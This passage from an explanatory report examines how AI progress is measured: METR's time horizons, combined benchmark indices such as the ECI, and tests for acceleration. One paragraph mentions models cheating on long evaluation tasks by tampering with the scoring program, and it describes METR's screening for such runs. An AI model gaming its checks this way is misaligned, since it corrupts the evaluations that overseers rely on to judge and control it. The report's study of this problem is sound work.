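| November 2026 | adds much longer and more open-ended tasks | recent models up to GPT-6 Astra | 3.6 months | 10 times |

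In the first version, horizons ran from 2 seconds for GPT-2, released in 2019, to 110 minutes for o3, which Kwa and colleagues added in a revision. The fitted doubling time was 207 days, with an interval of 166 to 240 days. The 80% horizons were four to six times shorter but doubled at almost the same rate, every 204 days. The model o3 was clearly above the fitted line, an early hint that growth had sped up.

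Part of the drop in doubling time from seven months to 4.3 comes from changes in the measurement. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* reports that, with the old tasks, the doubling time was 196 days for models since 2019 and 165 days for models since 2023. With the new tasks, it was 131 days for models since 2023. So about half of the drop came from fitting the trend from 2023 instead of 2019, which may well reflect faster progress. The other half came from changing the tasks and, to some extent, the selection of models. When METR combined old estimates for the three earliest models with new ones for the rest, the doubling time since 2019 stayed at 196 days.

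METR revised its task suite, adding 73 tasks, removing 15 and updating 53. On the revised suite, the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%, from 138 minutes to 214. Lowering the early estimates and raising the later ones makes the trend line steeper. If β stayed the same, GPT-5's predicted success on an eight-hour task would rise from 26% to 34%, even though the model had not changed. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty from the old ones, because it had no strict rule for choosing them.

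METR also changed its testing software, which had a smaller effect. On the original tasks, o3's horizon fell from 94 minutes to 78 with the new software, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 to 164. These changes are well within the confidence intervals, although GPT-4o and o3 scored significantly higher on the old software.

Kinniment and colleagues published the third version on 20 November 2026. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon keeps doubling roughly every 3.6 months. News reports compared the 3.6 months with a doubling time of four months in "the original" chart, but the original figure was seven months. Four months is close to the January 2026 result for models since 2023.

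The November doubling time of 3.6 months is about 110 days, just inside the January interval of 107 to 161 days, so it is weak evidence that growth accelerated further during 2026. It is better evidence that growth did not slow, since the fast pace continued on tasks far longer than any in the old suite. Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours in February. As a rough check, growing from 12 hours to a 40-hour week by September, when GPT-6 Astra came out, requires a doubling time of about four months.

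### Which kinds of work the horizon covers

METR's original tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They have clear instructions and results that a program can check. The people METR timed knew nothing about the project beforehand, so a two-hour task is one that a new employee or freelancer could finish in two hours.

Someone who already knows a project is usually much faster than a newcomer. Kwa and colleagues tested this with a small set of fixes to METR's own software. Outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. AI agents did about as well as the contractors' times predicted, but worse than the maintainers' times predicted. If that ratio held generally, a 12-hour horizon would correspond to between 40 minutes and 2.4 hours of work by an experienced member of the team, rather than a day and a half.

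Real work is also messier than test tasks. Kwa and colleagues scored their longer tasks for messiness on 16 features, such as limited resources, novelty and a changing environment. Models did worse on messier tasks than on tidier ones of the same length, but improved at a similar rate on both. This suggests that the horizon's growth rate is a better guide to performance on real jobs than its level, which is a poor one, at least across the limited range of messiness the researchers could test.

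METR also found similar exponential growth in several fields outside software, though the horizons were very different. A critic whose reply appeared on Transformer considers this weak confirmation because the other benchmarks share METR's problems: many of their task lengths are guesses, the tasks are unrealistic in similar ways, and AI companies train their models to do well on all of them. The objection is a serious one, because measurements with the same bias can agree and all be wrong. In some fields the method hardly works at all. Nguyen and Fithian cite METR's finding that, for questions about videos, the time a task takes people had little relation to whether AI succeeded at it. They also cite a 2026 study that found a weak relation across a broad range of economically useful tasks.

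The November update addressed the gap by including tasks that require judgement and whose answers no program can check. One task was to design a new test of AI that METR could use in its research. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in *MIT Technology Review*, reports that METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed tests useful. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

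Models improved at designing tests. In November METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", whereas a year earlier it had rated all models "clearly below the bar". These ratings have no unit, so nobody can express the improvement as a doubling time, and Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such work to remain hard to establish. A claim that AI's time horizon is a working week therefore applies only to tasks with checkable answers.

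### How much the human times matter

The scale depends on timing people accurately, and METR has timed people least on the long tasks that now matter most. In Time Horizon 1.1, only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more had measured human times, and experts estimated the rest. Faisal reports that most human times in the November suite are estimates too. This is largely because timing people on long tasks is expensive. Four people attempting one 40-hour task would need 160 paid hours, and some of them would probably fail.

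Even skilled people often fail. Kwa and colleagues count 286 successes in 558 human attempts at tasks from HCAST and RE-Bench, the collection of eight-hour research problems. METR leaves failed attempts out of its averages, so a person who gives up after ten hours does not lengthen the task's recorded time, even though the failure suggests the task is hard.

In late November 2026, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the results while allowing for such problems. Accounting for failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. Including the uncertainty in human times widened the confidence intervals by 14%. If the recorded times were consistently wrong by as much as people typically differ from one another, the horizons would be too high or too low by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time, however, changed by less than 10% in every variation.

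The growth rate is so stable because a constant error in the human times doesn't affect it. If every human time is too long by a factor c, every horizon is too long by the same factor, and ln(c × h) = ln c + ln h. The line on the chart moves up by ln c but keeps its slope. Kwa and colleagues trust the slope more than the horizon of any particular model for a similar reason, because an unusually easy selection of tasks raises the horizons of all models together.

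A percentage error in task lengths does not cancel out of the doubling time if it differs between short and long tasks. Suppose that a tenfold increase in recorded length corresponds to only an eightfold increase in true length. On a log scale, horizons would then grow about 10% more slowly than the chart shows, and a measured doubling time of 4.3 months would really be about 4.8. Errors of this type can be much larger. Kwa and colleagues also applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, where task lengths are estimates of the time needed by an engineer who knows the code. The doubling time was about 70 days, compared with 143 days for 2024 models on METR's own tasks. One possible explanation is that the estimates for the easier tasks were too short, which would make early models look weaker and the growth steeper.

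ErnestScribbler could not test for one such bias, because the public data do not show whether METR gave harder tasks to stronger people. If it did, the recorded times for long tasks are shorter than a typical professional would need. Recent models' horizons would then be longer than METR estimated, and the true doubling time would be shorter than the published one.

### Running out of hard tasks

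METR needs tasks that a model often fails, as well as tasks it often completes, to find the length at which the model succeeds half the time. By early 2026 the suite contained few tasks the best models could not do. The 95% interval around the 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, a 12-fold range. At a doubling time of 4.3 months, models would need nearly 16 months to progress from the bottom of that range to the top.

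For this reason, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, did not take the 12 hours literally in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, but still took the result seriously. In January, when the longest horizon was about five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5, Cotra had guessed that the best horizon at the end of 2026 would be about 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance that it would exceed about 40. Opus 4.6 came out only two and a half months after Opus 4.5, and even the low end of its interval roughly matched Opus 4.5's central estimate. The data could not show whether Opus 4.6 was slightly or vastly better, but they made it unlikely that the frontier had fallen back.

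When an estimate depends on few tasks, technical choices in the analysis also matter more. In a March note on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) describes correcting a mistake in regularisation, a setting that keeps fitted curves from taking extreme shapes. The correction lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and had less effect on older ones. In May, when adding an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the existing tasks.

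METR's main remedy has been to add longer tasks. In January, it doubled the number of tasks of eight hours or more, which lowered the upper end of Opus 4.5's interval from 4.4 to 2.3 times its estimated horizon. The November suite extended the range further, enough to allow for a horizon of a working week, but only by relying mostly on estimates of how long the tasks take humans. In the update's title, METR acknowledges that capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

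Even when there are enough long tasks, the cheating METR encounters on them can distort the top of the scale. Suppose a model honestly completes 40% of 16-hour tasks and gets credit for another 10% by tampering with the scoring program. With the same β as GPT-5, its true horizon is just under 10 hours, but a curve fitted through the inflated result puts it at 16. METR uses language models, keyword searches and human readers to find suspicious runs in the records. Several people then review the flagged runs and change the scores where necessary. METR also checks that the model had a large enough computing budget, since running out would make the measured horizon too short.

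These checks are one reason an evaluation usually takes at least one to two weeks, although the runs could finish in about a day. METR also doesn't test every important model. In the summer of 2026, its results page still had no horizon for GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.7. A gap or flat stretch on the chart may therefore just mean that METR hasn't measured the models released then.

### Equal multiples of time are not equal steps in difficulty

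METR's chart has a logarithmic axis, on which going from 3 minutes to 30 takes up as much space as going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Readers naturally take the two steps to be equally hard. Nguyen and Fithian tested this assumption on METR's 228 tasks by replacing the straight line inside its formula with a flexible curve:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × f(log₂ t)

Here α is a model's ability and f converts human time into difficulty for AI. The data determine the shape of f, except that longer tasks cannot be easier on average. METR's method assumes that f is a straight line.

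The fitted curve is close to straight over most of the range but nearly flat between about 2 and 30 minutes. Tasks there are about equally hard for AI, even though they take people very different amounts of time. A model that can do 3-minute tasks needs only a modest improvement to do 30-minute ones, but the next tenfold step, to 5 hours, requires a much larger gain. Even if ability grew steadily, AI would pass a stated limit inside the flat region, such as 20 minutes, soon after a limit of 5 minutes.

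To check that the extra flexibility was not just fitting noise, Nguyen and Fithian divided the 79 task families into five groups, fitted the curve to four, predicted the results on the fifth, and repeated this until they had predicted every group. Their two versions did better than a refined form of METR's method on all 12 measures of accuracy. Much of the gain came from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and for some of these their horizon estimate fell outside METR's 95% interval.

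The reanalysis does not challenge the exponential growth on METR's chart, and one finding partly supports it. Nguyen and Fithian also plotted each model's ability, α, without converting it into minutes. After rescaling, the abilities almost coincided with METR's horizons and were closer to them than the corrected horizons were. This is probably because METR's straight line averages over the whole suite and so passes smoothly through the flat region. In effect, METR's chart shows ability rising steadily, but its labels in minutes are somewhat wrong in one part of the scale.

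That agreement may not hold for longer tasks. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason in advance to expect tasks beyond the current 30-hour range to continue the straight line. Going from a one-week project to a two-week one could be easy for AI, if the second week is mostly more of the same, or hard, if early mistakes accumulate. A fit that assumes a straight line would not reveal which is true. Estimating ability from the pattern of successes and failures alone avoids the assumption and lets researchers include tests that nobody has timed people on. However, the resulting number has no natural unit, so it is harder to explain than an hour of work.

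## Measuring pace by joining many benchmarks

METR's scale needs people to attempt the tasks, or experts to estimate how long the tasks would take people. Researchers can avoid both by combining existing benchmark results into one scale, where a model's position depends only on which tests it took and how well it did on them.

Researchers have to join tests because each one distinguishes between models only within a narrow range of ability. As Ho and colleagues point out, GPT-2 and the original GPT would both score 0% on FrontierMath, although GPT-2 was far more capable. o1 and o3 would probably both score close to 100% on WinoGrande, a common-sense test from 2019. A chart from GPT-2 to o3 needs both tests and a way to estimate how much harder one is than the other.

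### How a model gets a place on the scale

The method comes from item response theory, which examiners use to compare people who sat different papers. In that theory, the chance of answering a question correctly depends on the person's ability minus the question's difficulty, multiplied by a slope. Ho and colleagues treat a whole benchmark as if it were one question. Their formula is easier to use when turned round:

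ln(score / (1 − score)) = α(C − D)

As before, C is the model's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the slope. The left side is the log-odds of success, which is 0 for a score of 50%, 1 for 73%, 2 for 88% and −1 for 27%.

Suppose there are three models and two tests. Both tests have a slope of 1, and the easy test's difficulty is set at 0. Only model B has taken both.

| Model | Easy test | Hard test | Ability |
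|---|---|---|---|
| A | 27% | not run (predicted 2%) | −1 |
| B | 88% | 27% | 2 |
| C | not run (predicted 98%) | 73% | 4 |

Scores on the easy test put A's ability at −1 and B's at 2. B scored 27% on the hard test, which places B one unit below that test's difficulty, so the difficulty is 3. C scored 73% on the same test, which places C one unit above its difficulty, at 4. A and C have no test in common, yet the calculation places them five units apart and predicts the two missing scores.

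The link between the tests depends entirely on B. If a poor test setup had lowered B's score on the hard test to 12%, the test's estimated difficulty would be 4 and C's estimated ability would be 5, even though C had not changed.

B's scores alone also can't determine the hard test's slope. If the slope were 2 instead of 1, the same scores would give the test a difficulty of 2.5 and C an ability of 3, halving the distance from B to C. Running A on the hard test would not help much. Its predicted score is 1.8% with a slope of 1 and 0.1% with a slope of 2, so on a test with 50 questions it could easily get zero either way. Running more models of middling ability on both tests is the best way to determine the slope.

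The zero and the unit of the scale are arbitrary. Adding 100 to every ability and difficulty leaves all the predictions the same, and so does doubling them and halving the slopes. Ho and colleagues set the zero and the unit by giving the WinoGrande benchmark a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1.

### 0.55 units a year

Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations of model and benchmark. Some scores came from Epoch AI's own runs, which use a consistent setup, and others from outside sources that often don't. The researchers excluded models with results on fewer than four benchmarks. They then fitted the abilities, difficulties and slopes by minimizing the squared errors in the predicted scores, with a mild penalty for extreme values.

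This calculation does not use release dates, so it does not force abilities to rise steadily. Yet the abilities of frontier models since 2023 lay near a straight line that rose by 0.55 units a year, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 0.67. GPT-4 scored 1.60, GPT-4.5 scored 2.09 and GPT-5 scored 2.65, so a year's progress was about the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.

To make the units easier to interpret, Ho and colleagues compared them with METR's measurements and found a close relationship (R² = 0.85):

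time horizon in minutes = e^(3.69C − 4.58)

The conversion formula gives GPT-5 a horizon of 181 minutes, between METR's estimates of 137 minutes with its older tasks and 214 with its newer ones. A gain of 0.55 units a year multiplies the horizon by 7.6, so it doubles about every four months. METR's figure since 2023 is 4.3 months. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because the formula was fitted to METR's horizons.

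The growth rate did not depend much on which benchmarks were included. When the researchers dropped benchmarks at random, 100 times over, the median growth rate was 0.54 units a year, and 95% of the results lay between 0.43 and 0.64. Using a different benchmark to fix the scale changed little. They also checked whether leading companies might be training models for the benchmarks they report. Models' estimated capability was 0.12 units higher on those benchmarks than on others, equivalent to two and a half months of progress. Random splits of the benchmarks often produced gaps as large, so this one could be due to chance.

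A single number may not be enough to describe a model. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the formula explained 81% of the variation on average, but some of its errors had a pattern. Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, a test that involves images, while Google's Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench.

*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* found that a single factor accounted for 90% of the variation in scores across 19 models and five benchmarks, compared with 40% to 60% in typical intelligence tests for people. This is partly because later models are better than earlier ones at everything. Among four models from September 2024 onwards, tested on four benchmarks, the share was 64%. The drop could mean that reasoning models are specialising, but four models are far too few to show it.

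### The Epoch Capabilities Index and its relatives

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) applies the same approach to data that Epoch AI keeps updating. Epoch AI set the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. One of Ho and colleagues' units therefore equals 24 to 29 points, depending on the version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and 0.55 units equals 13 to 16 points. Epoch AI's trend of 14 points a year for reasoning models is within that range. When the index came out, five points corresponded roughly to a doubling of METR's time horizon, so at 14 points a year the time horizon would double every 4.3 months.

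A model needs results on at least four benchmarks to get a score. Epoch AI also publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. A model that scores 160 in mathematics and 155 overall does as well on mathematics tests as one would expect from a model that scores 160 overall. Epoch AI refits all the scores together, so new results can change the scores of old models. Anyone measuring a trend should take all the scores from one edition of the index.

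The margins of error matter when a new model sets a record. In Epoch AI's data on the frontier, the 90% interval was 145.3 to 148.5 for o3 and 151.5 to 158.4 for Gemini 3 Pro. At 14 points a year, those intervals span about three and six months of progress. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported a record of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2. That is above the earlier trend for reasoning models, but one score isn't enough to tell how much the trend has changed.

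Epoch AI has since revised the calculation. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) describes a version that gives better-justified margins of error and allows direct comparisons between two models. Within days, Tim H (2026) criticized it in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*. The likely reason for this sensitivity is that the log-odds of 100% are infinite, so a calculation that uses log-odds has to replace a perfect score with a slightly lower one. Using 99% gives log-odds of 4.6, while using 99.9% gives 6.9. On a test with a slope of 1, that choice changes the implied ability by 2.3 units, or about four years of progress at 0.55 a year. Results on other tests would reduce the effect, but perfect scores are becoming common.

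Anthropic's own version of the ECI, called AECI, first appeared in the safety documentation for Claude Mythos Preview. According to the notes page *Epoch AI*, it covers about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly internal. Few results link the internal benchmarks to the public ones, so AECI scores are not comparable with ECI scores. As in the example with models A, B and C, a scale with few links depends heavily on the models that provide them.

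Outsiders can't rerun AECI, and Anthropic published the results only as a chart, so *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI* uses values read off that chart. METR's staff reviewed internal benchmark data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Even with that access, METR's estimates of the new rate of progress on AECI ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier rate, depending on how it did the analysis, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

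METR has also built its own combined index, the MCI. Kinniment and colleagues describe the modelling method in an appendix to the November update that contains the latest time horizons. METR has good reason to want a second measure, because it has timed few people on its longest tasks and a combined index can be built without human times.

### Pretraining loss as a yardstick

Pretraining loss can be used to compare language models without joining benchmarks, because every model can try to predict the same sample of text. It also doesn't saturate the way a test does. A test marks each answer right or wrong, so two models that always choose the right answer get the same score, but their losses still differ if one gives the right answer a higher probability. A model that gives the actual next word a probability of 90% has a loss of 0.105 on that word, while one that gives it 95% has a loss of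 0.051.

Small differences in loss can be measured because text is plentiful. If the loss varies by about 2 from one word to the next, averaging over a million words reduces the uncertainty to roughly 0.002. Cotra and Denain found that the loss of OpenAI's models fell by 0.022 a year before 2026, which is well above that uncertainty. Loss has a floor, since nobody could predict every next word with certainty, but models approaching it would still differ measurably.

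Lorica notes that falls in loss have accompanied advances in reasoning, mathematics and cybersecurity. But loss misses the effect of later training, which accounts for much of the gap between GPT-4o's capability score of 127 and o3's 149. If those scores are on the ECI scale, the gap equals more than a year and a half of progress at 14 points a year, and loss shows almost none of it. Loss also averages over all the text, so it gives the decisive step in a proof no more weight than a comma. Like the indices, it doesn't show how much better a model becomes for each step along the scale.

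### The objection that no scale has equal steps

Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that this problem affects every measure of AI ability. Saying that progress has doubled in speed requires a scale on which each step represents the same amount of improvement, as each degree Celsius represents the same amount of warming. Someone who gets six questions right out of ten is probably better at mathematics than someone who gets four, but that doesn't make them 50% better. Lewis thinks AI measures similarly put models in roughly the right order, but that the sizes of the gaps come from how researchers built the scale.

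The table shows four invented models, released a year apart, on three scales. Its values are based on the assumptions that five index points double the time horizon, that the test has a difficulty of 140, and that every ten index points add two to a model's log-odds of success on the test.

| Model | Index | Time horizon | Score on one test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 130 | 10 minutes | 12% |
| 2 | 140 | 40 minutes | 50% |
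| 3 | 150 | 2 hours 40 minutes | 88% |
| 4 | 160 | 10 hours 40 minutes | 98% |

All three columns cover the same models in the same order, but progress is steady on the index, accelerates when measured in hours, and eventually slows on the test.

Lewis argues that nobody should treat hours as a direct measure of ability. METR estimated time horizons of 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 for Opus 4.6. That increase is larger in minutes than all the progress up to Opus 4.5, but it is only 1.3 doublings, compared with about 13 between GPT-2 and Opus 4.5. Lewis suggests that the exponential trend may reflect people more than AI, since the time people need rises exponentially as tasks get harder for them. A child may take thousands of times as long as a mathematician to solve a problem, but the mathematician is not necessarily thousands of times as able.

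The index avoids this absurdity, but its steps depend on the S-curve in the formula. That curve treats a rise from 50% to 73% as equal to one from 73% to 88%, on every test with the same slope. When Ho and colleagues replaced the curve with a straight line that stops at 0% and 100%, it fitted the data equally well. They take this as a sign that the method is robust, while Lewis takes it to mean that the data can't show which steps are equal. If each benchmark can have a differently shaped curve, the results determine only the order of the models.

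Lewis's second objection is that designers choose questions that separate the models of the day, so the tests change along with the models they measure. Lewis calculates that benchmarks released from 2024 onwards have slopes about 1.5 times as steep as earlier ones, or twice as steep without the penalty on extreme values. Many of them test mathematics, coding and long reasoning, which are the strengths of reasoning models. Adding them could have biased the index towards those models, and Lewis suspects that this explains some or all of the 2024 rise in ECI growth. Lewis admits that the same pattern would appear if the formula had handled the steeper tests correctly.

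### What survives if only the order counts

We can answer some questions about pace by knowing only how models rank. Stretching or squeezing the scale doesn't change any verdict in this table, as long as better models stay above worse ones.

| Claim | Does it survive? |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 is more capable than GPT-5 | Yes (174 against 150) |
| The frontier passed GPT-5's level in a certain month | Yes |
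| Company B is eight months behind company A | Yes |
| B went from GPT-4's level to GPT-5's in half the time A took | Yes |
| The frontier moved twice as fast this year as last year | No |
| Progress is linear, or exponential | No |

The fourth claim holds however long the stretch really is, because both companies covered the same distance and the claim compares only the time they took. The fifth compares two different stretches, so it needs an assumption about their relative lengths. Claims that AI progress, or one company's progress, has doubled in speed are of this kind. All six verdicts still depend on measurement error, and none of them corrects for an index that has put the models in the wrong order.

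Counting ranks would not measure pace better. Lewis finds that ECI scores correlate at about 0.97 with the models' ranks, so a chart of ranks looks much like a chart of the index. But a company that split one big improvement into a hundred small releases would move the frontier up by a hundred ranks instead of one.

Epoch AI holds that the ECI has equal steps, so in theory going from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as going from 140 to 150. It accepts that the slope of the trend means nothing by itself and that other things people care about may not rise in line with the index. But it treats a change in slope as a sign of faster or slower progress, and Lewis rejects that inference.

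Ho and colleagues found that the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5 on Epoch AI's index was possibly twice the gap between GPT-3 and GPT-4, although the earlier jump had impressed many people more. They suggested that the many releases between GPT-4 and GPT-5 had made the later jump less noticeable, or that sparse data on older models had distorted the index. Lewis's explanation is that the sizes of the gaps were never meaningful. People's impressions are also a poor standard, so the mismatch doesn't refute the index, but it does show that Epoch AI has assumed, rather than measured, that equal gaps are "equally impressive".

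A better defence is that index points predict results. A model's position on the index forecasts its scores on tests it hasn't taken and, fairly well, its time horizon. Lewis grants that researchers might even build a set of tests with identical slopes, on which a point would always mean the same change in the odds of a correct answer. That would be a true scale of how well models answer benchmark questions, but treating it as a scale of general ability would still be a guess. That guess is needed to judge whether AI itself is improving twice as fast, but not to forecast when models will pass the next benchmark.

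A practical way to report a speedup is to name the scale, as in "the index gained twice as many points this year", and to ask how distorted the scale would have to be for the change to be an illusion. For a doubling, the later points would have to represent half as much progress as the earlier ones. Such a distortion would occur at a particular level on the scale, so each developer's trend should steepen when its models reach that level, whatever the date. If developers at different levels all speed up in the same few months, the scale is a less likely explanation, unless a batch of new tests arrived at the same time.

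## Testing whether growth is steady, has jumped or is stalling

A steep stretch on a chart of AI progress may be an ordinary wobble, a one-off jump or a lasting change of speed. Which one it is affects estimates of when AI will pass a limit. Suppose the best AI systems score 130 on some index and the top score rises by 7 points a year, so that it will pass a limit at 158 in four years. A one-off jump of 7 points brings that date forward by one year. A doubling of speed brings it forward by two years, and by more for more distant limits. The jump and the doubling can look the same in the first few months.

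### Comparing rival curves on later data

The usual way to tell them apart has four steps.

1. Choose the scale. A straight line on the logarithm of the time horizon means exponential growth in hours, so "steady" has no meaning until the scale is fixed.
2. Choose which models count, such as only those that set a record, or only the main numbered releases.
3. Fit several rival curves, including one that stays straight, one that speeds up and one that levels off.
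4. Hide the latest results, fit each curve to the rest and measure how far its predictions miss. Then move the cut-off date later and repeat.

The last step is there because a curve with more adjustable parameters nearly always fits the known data better, even when it predicts worse.

The scores that Epoch AI published for its index in September 2026 provide a small example. Suppose a forecaster uses only the scores up to GPT-5's release in August 2025 and fits two lines. One is fitted to all 11 record-setting models since GPT-4 and rises by 12.3 points a year. The other is fitted to only the six reasoning models among them and rises by 14.0 points a year. The table compares both lines with the four records set in the next six months.

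| Record | Date | Actual score | One line for all models | Line for reasoning models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Pro | October 2025 | 150.3 | 150.2 | 152.6 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 153.1 | 151.6 | 154.2 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 155.1 | 152.4 | 155.1 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | February 2026 | 156.2 | 154.3 | 157.3 |
| Typical error (root mean square) | | | 1.8 | 1.4 |

The line for reasoning models wins, but only just. Without GPT-5.2 Pro, the errors would be 1.4 for the single line and 1.6 for the other, and the verdict would flip. The test is much more decisive about a third candidate, the line through the older, non-reasoning models. It rises by about 6 points a year and misses all four records by 11 to 15 points. (A forecaster at the time would have had slightly different scores, since Epoch AI refits the whole index as results come in.)

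### The size of a jump

A jump is easiest to understand as the amount of time it saves:

jump in years = (result − earlier trend on that date) / earlier yearly rate

OpenAI released o1, an early reasoning model, on 17 December 2024, and it scored 142.7. Epoch AI's trend line for non-reasoning models was at 134.3 that day and rising by 6.4 points a year. The 8.4-point gap equals about 1.3 years of growth on that line (8.4 / 6.4), so o1 arrived about 16 months early. The gap was also larger than the usual scatter, because o1 scored well above Epoch AI's 90% range for the next non-reasoning model, which ran from 129.0 to 139.2.

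A one-off jump explains only part of o1's 8.4-point lead over the old line. When the first reasoning models came out in September 2024, the new line started 4.7 points above the old one. By December, its steeper slope had added another 2.0 points. o1 beat the new line by the remaining 1.7.

The size of a jump in years depends heavily on the earlier trend used for comparison. Epoch AI's line for non-reasoning models includes some that came out after o1. A line through only the five records set before September 2024 rises by 2.3 points a year and puts o1 more than five years ahead. That figure is not credible, because dividing by a small and uncertain rate can make any gap look enormous. It is safer to give the jump in points as well as in years, and to name the models behind the trend. The choice of trend also matters for GPT-5, which was 1.8 years ahead of the old line, extended to August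 2025, but exactly on the line for reasoning models.

### Epoch AI's test of four measures

The most thorough use of this procedure is Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), which came out in April. It covers four measures:

- the Epoch Capabilities Index, with GPT-3.5 added to extend it back to March 2022
- the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon
- a mathematics index, which combines results on individual questions from several contests and benchmarks, including FrontierMath
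- an index made from WeirdML V2, a test in which models write code for unusual machine-learning problems.

The researchers fitted eight curves to each measure. In the formulas, t is time in years and the other letters are constants fitted to the data.

| Curve | Formula | What it implies |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | a + bt | Constant speed |
| Reasoning split | Two separate lines | A jump and a new speed with reasoning models |
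| Bent line | Straight, or with one bend | At most one change of speed |
| Log-augmented | a + t(b + c ln t) | Speed rises ever more slowly |
| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² | Speed rises by the same amount each year |
| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p above 1 | Speed keeps rising, at a rate set by p |
| Exponential | a + be^(ct) | Speed rises by the same percentage each year |
| Hyperbolic | a + b/(t₀ − t) | Progress becomes infinite at date t₀ |

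For each measure, they began with just enough early data to fit the curves, at least four or five points, and predicted all the later results. They then added one result at a time and predicted again. They had decided in advance to judge the curves mainly by their errors over the following six months, long enough to count as forecasting but short enough for the few years of data available. To test the ranking, they removed single results, or blocks of a tenth of the data, and checked whether another curve came first. Any curve that beat the winner in at least 5% of these trials joined the set of best performers.

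Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration rather than a single straight line since 2023. Separating reasoning models from the others gave the best predictions overall. Reasoning models started from a higher level and then improved two to three times as fast. But several smoothly accelerating curves also did well on individual measures, so the study doesn't show whether progress sped up once or has been speeding up all along. The two possibilities lead to very different forecasts for 2028.

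The winning curve also benefited from hindsight, which testing on later data doesn't remove. The researchers knew in 2026 that reasoning models had turned out to matter, so they knew where to start a new line, but a forecaster in August 2024 didn't. The eight candidates also didn't include a curve that levels off at a ceiling, though the bent line and the split could both have revealed a slowdown.

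WeirdML was the exception, with a single straight line predicting it best. Epoch AI suggests this is because the test allows only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that recent training hasn't focused on. Alternatively, there may be too little data to reveal a change, since the WeirdML data include only about a year of models from before the reasoning era.

The three measures that sped up lean heavily towards mathematics and programming. AI companies have deliberately worked on both, and both suit reinforcement learning because a computer can check the answers. Newsroom America notes in its summary of the debate over METR's chart that such training is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, as in choosing a new research direction. The three results are therefore weaker evidence than three independent confirmations would be. However,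 automatic checking can't fully explain the speed-up, because WeirdML, which is not among the three, is also a programming test that a computer scores. The study has no measure of work that is hard to check, so we can't tell from it whether such work sped up less.

METR's horizons have a further weakness as evidence of acceleration, because most of the longer tasks have only estimated lengths. METR acknowledges that a consistent error in these estimates would distort the apparent acceleration in 2025. It later tried to correct for random errors in task lengths and found that this might lower recent 50% horizons by about 30%, though it couldn't rule out any reduction from zero to 60%. If horizons seem to double three times in a year, but the first horizon is right and the last should be 30% lower, the true doubling time is 4.8 months instead of four, so the acceleration would be smaller but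 still present.

### Why Epoch AI has two sets of figures for 2024

Epoch AI has published two estimates of the 2024 speed-up that seem to conflict. In one, the frontier rose by 8.3 points a year until 8 April 2024 and by 15.5 points a year afterwards. In the other, the rate is 6 points a year for non-reasoning models and 14 for reasoning models. The two analyses use different data and rules for drawing the trend lines.

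The first estimate uses a single line with one bend, fitted to 17 record-setting models from December 2021 to December 2025. The two halves meet at the bend, so the line can't jump. When the frontier jumps, the fitted line bends earlier and climbs more steeply instead, which probably explains why the bend falls five months before the first reasoning model. The second estimate uses two unconnected lines, which allow for the 4.7-point step in September.

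The two estimates of the rate before the break differ mainly because their data start at different points. The record rose from 104 in December 2021 to about 126 with GPT-4 in March 2023, then gained less than one point in the next 11 months. The first estimate includes that steep climb, while the second starts with GPT-4, which was unusually strong for its time and so makes the line flatter.

The bent line did better than a straight one on two standard scores that penalise extra parameters. On one of them, the evidence favoured the bend by 13.5 to 1. When the researchers redrew the data at random 2,000 times, the bent line did better 90% of the time on that score and about 80% on the stricter one. The date of the bend is much less certain, with a 90% range from March 2023 to August 2024, and the speed-up could be anything from 1.3 to 3.1 times. The same method applied to METR's horizons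 gave a 40% acceleration in October 2024. For someone who needs the recent pace, either 14 or 15 points a year is close enough. The claim that AI progress "doubled" in 2024 is much less reliable, because it depends on the slower rate before the break.

### How releases create bursts and lulls

The frontier on these charts moves only when a company releases a model, so a change in the timing of releases can look like a change in the pace of research. Suppose the best model that companies could release improves by a constant 14 points a year. If they release a model every six months, the public frontier is 3.5 points behind on average. If they switch to monthly releases, the average gap shrinks to 0.6 points. The switch adds a one-time gain of 2.9 points to the public frontier, so progress that year looks about 20% faster than it is.

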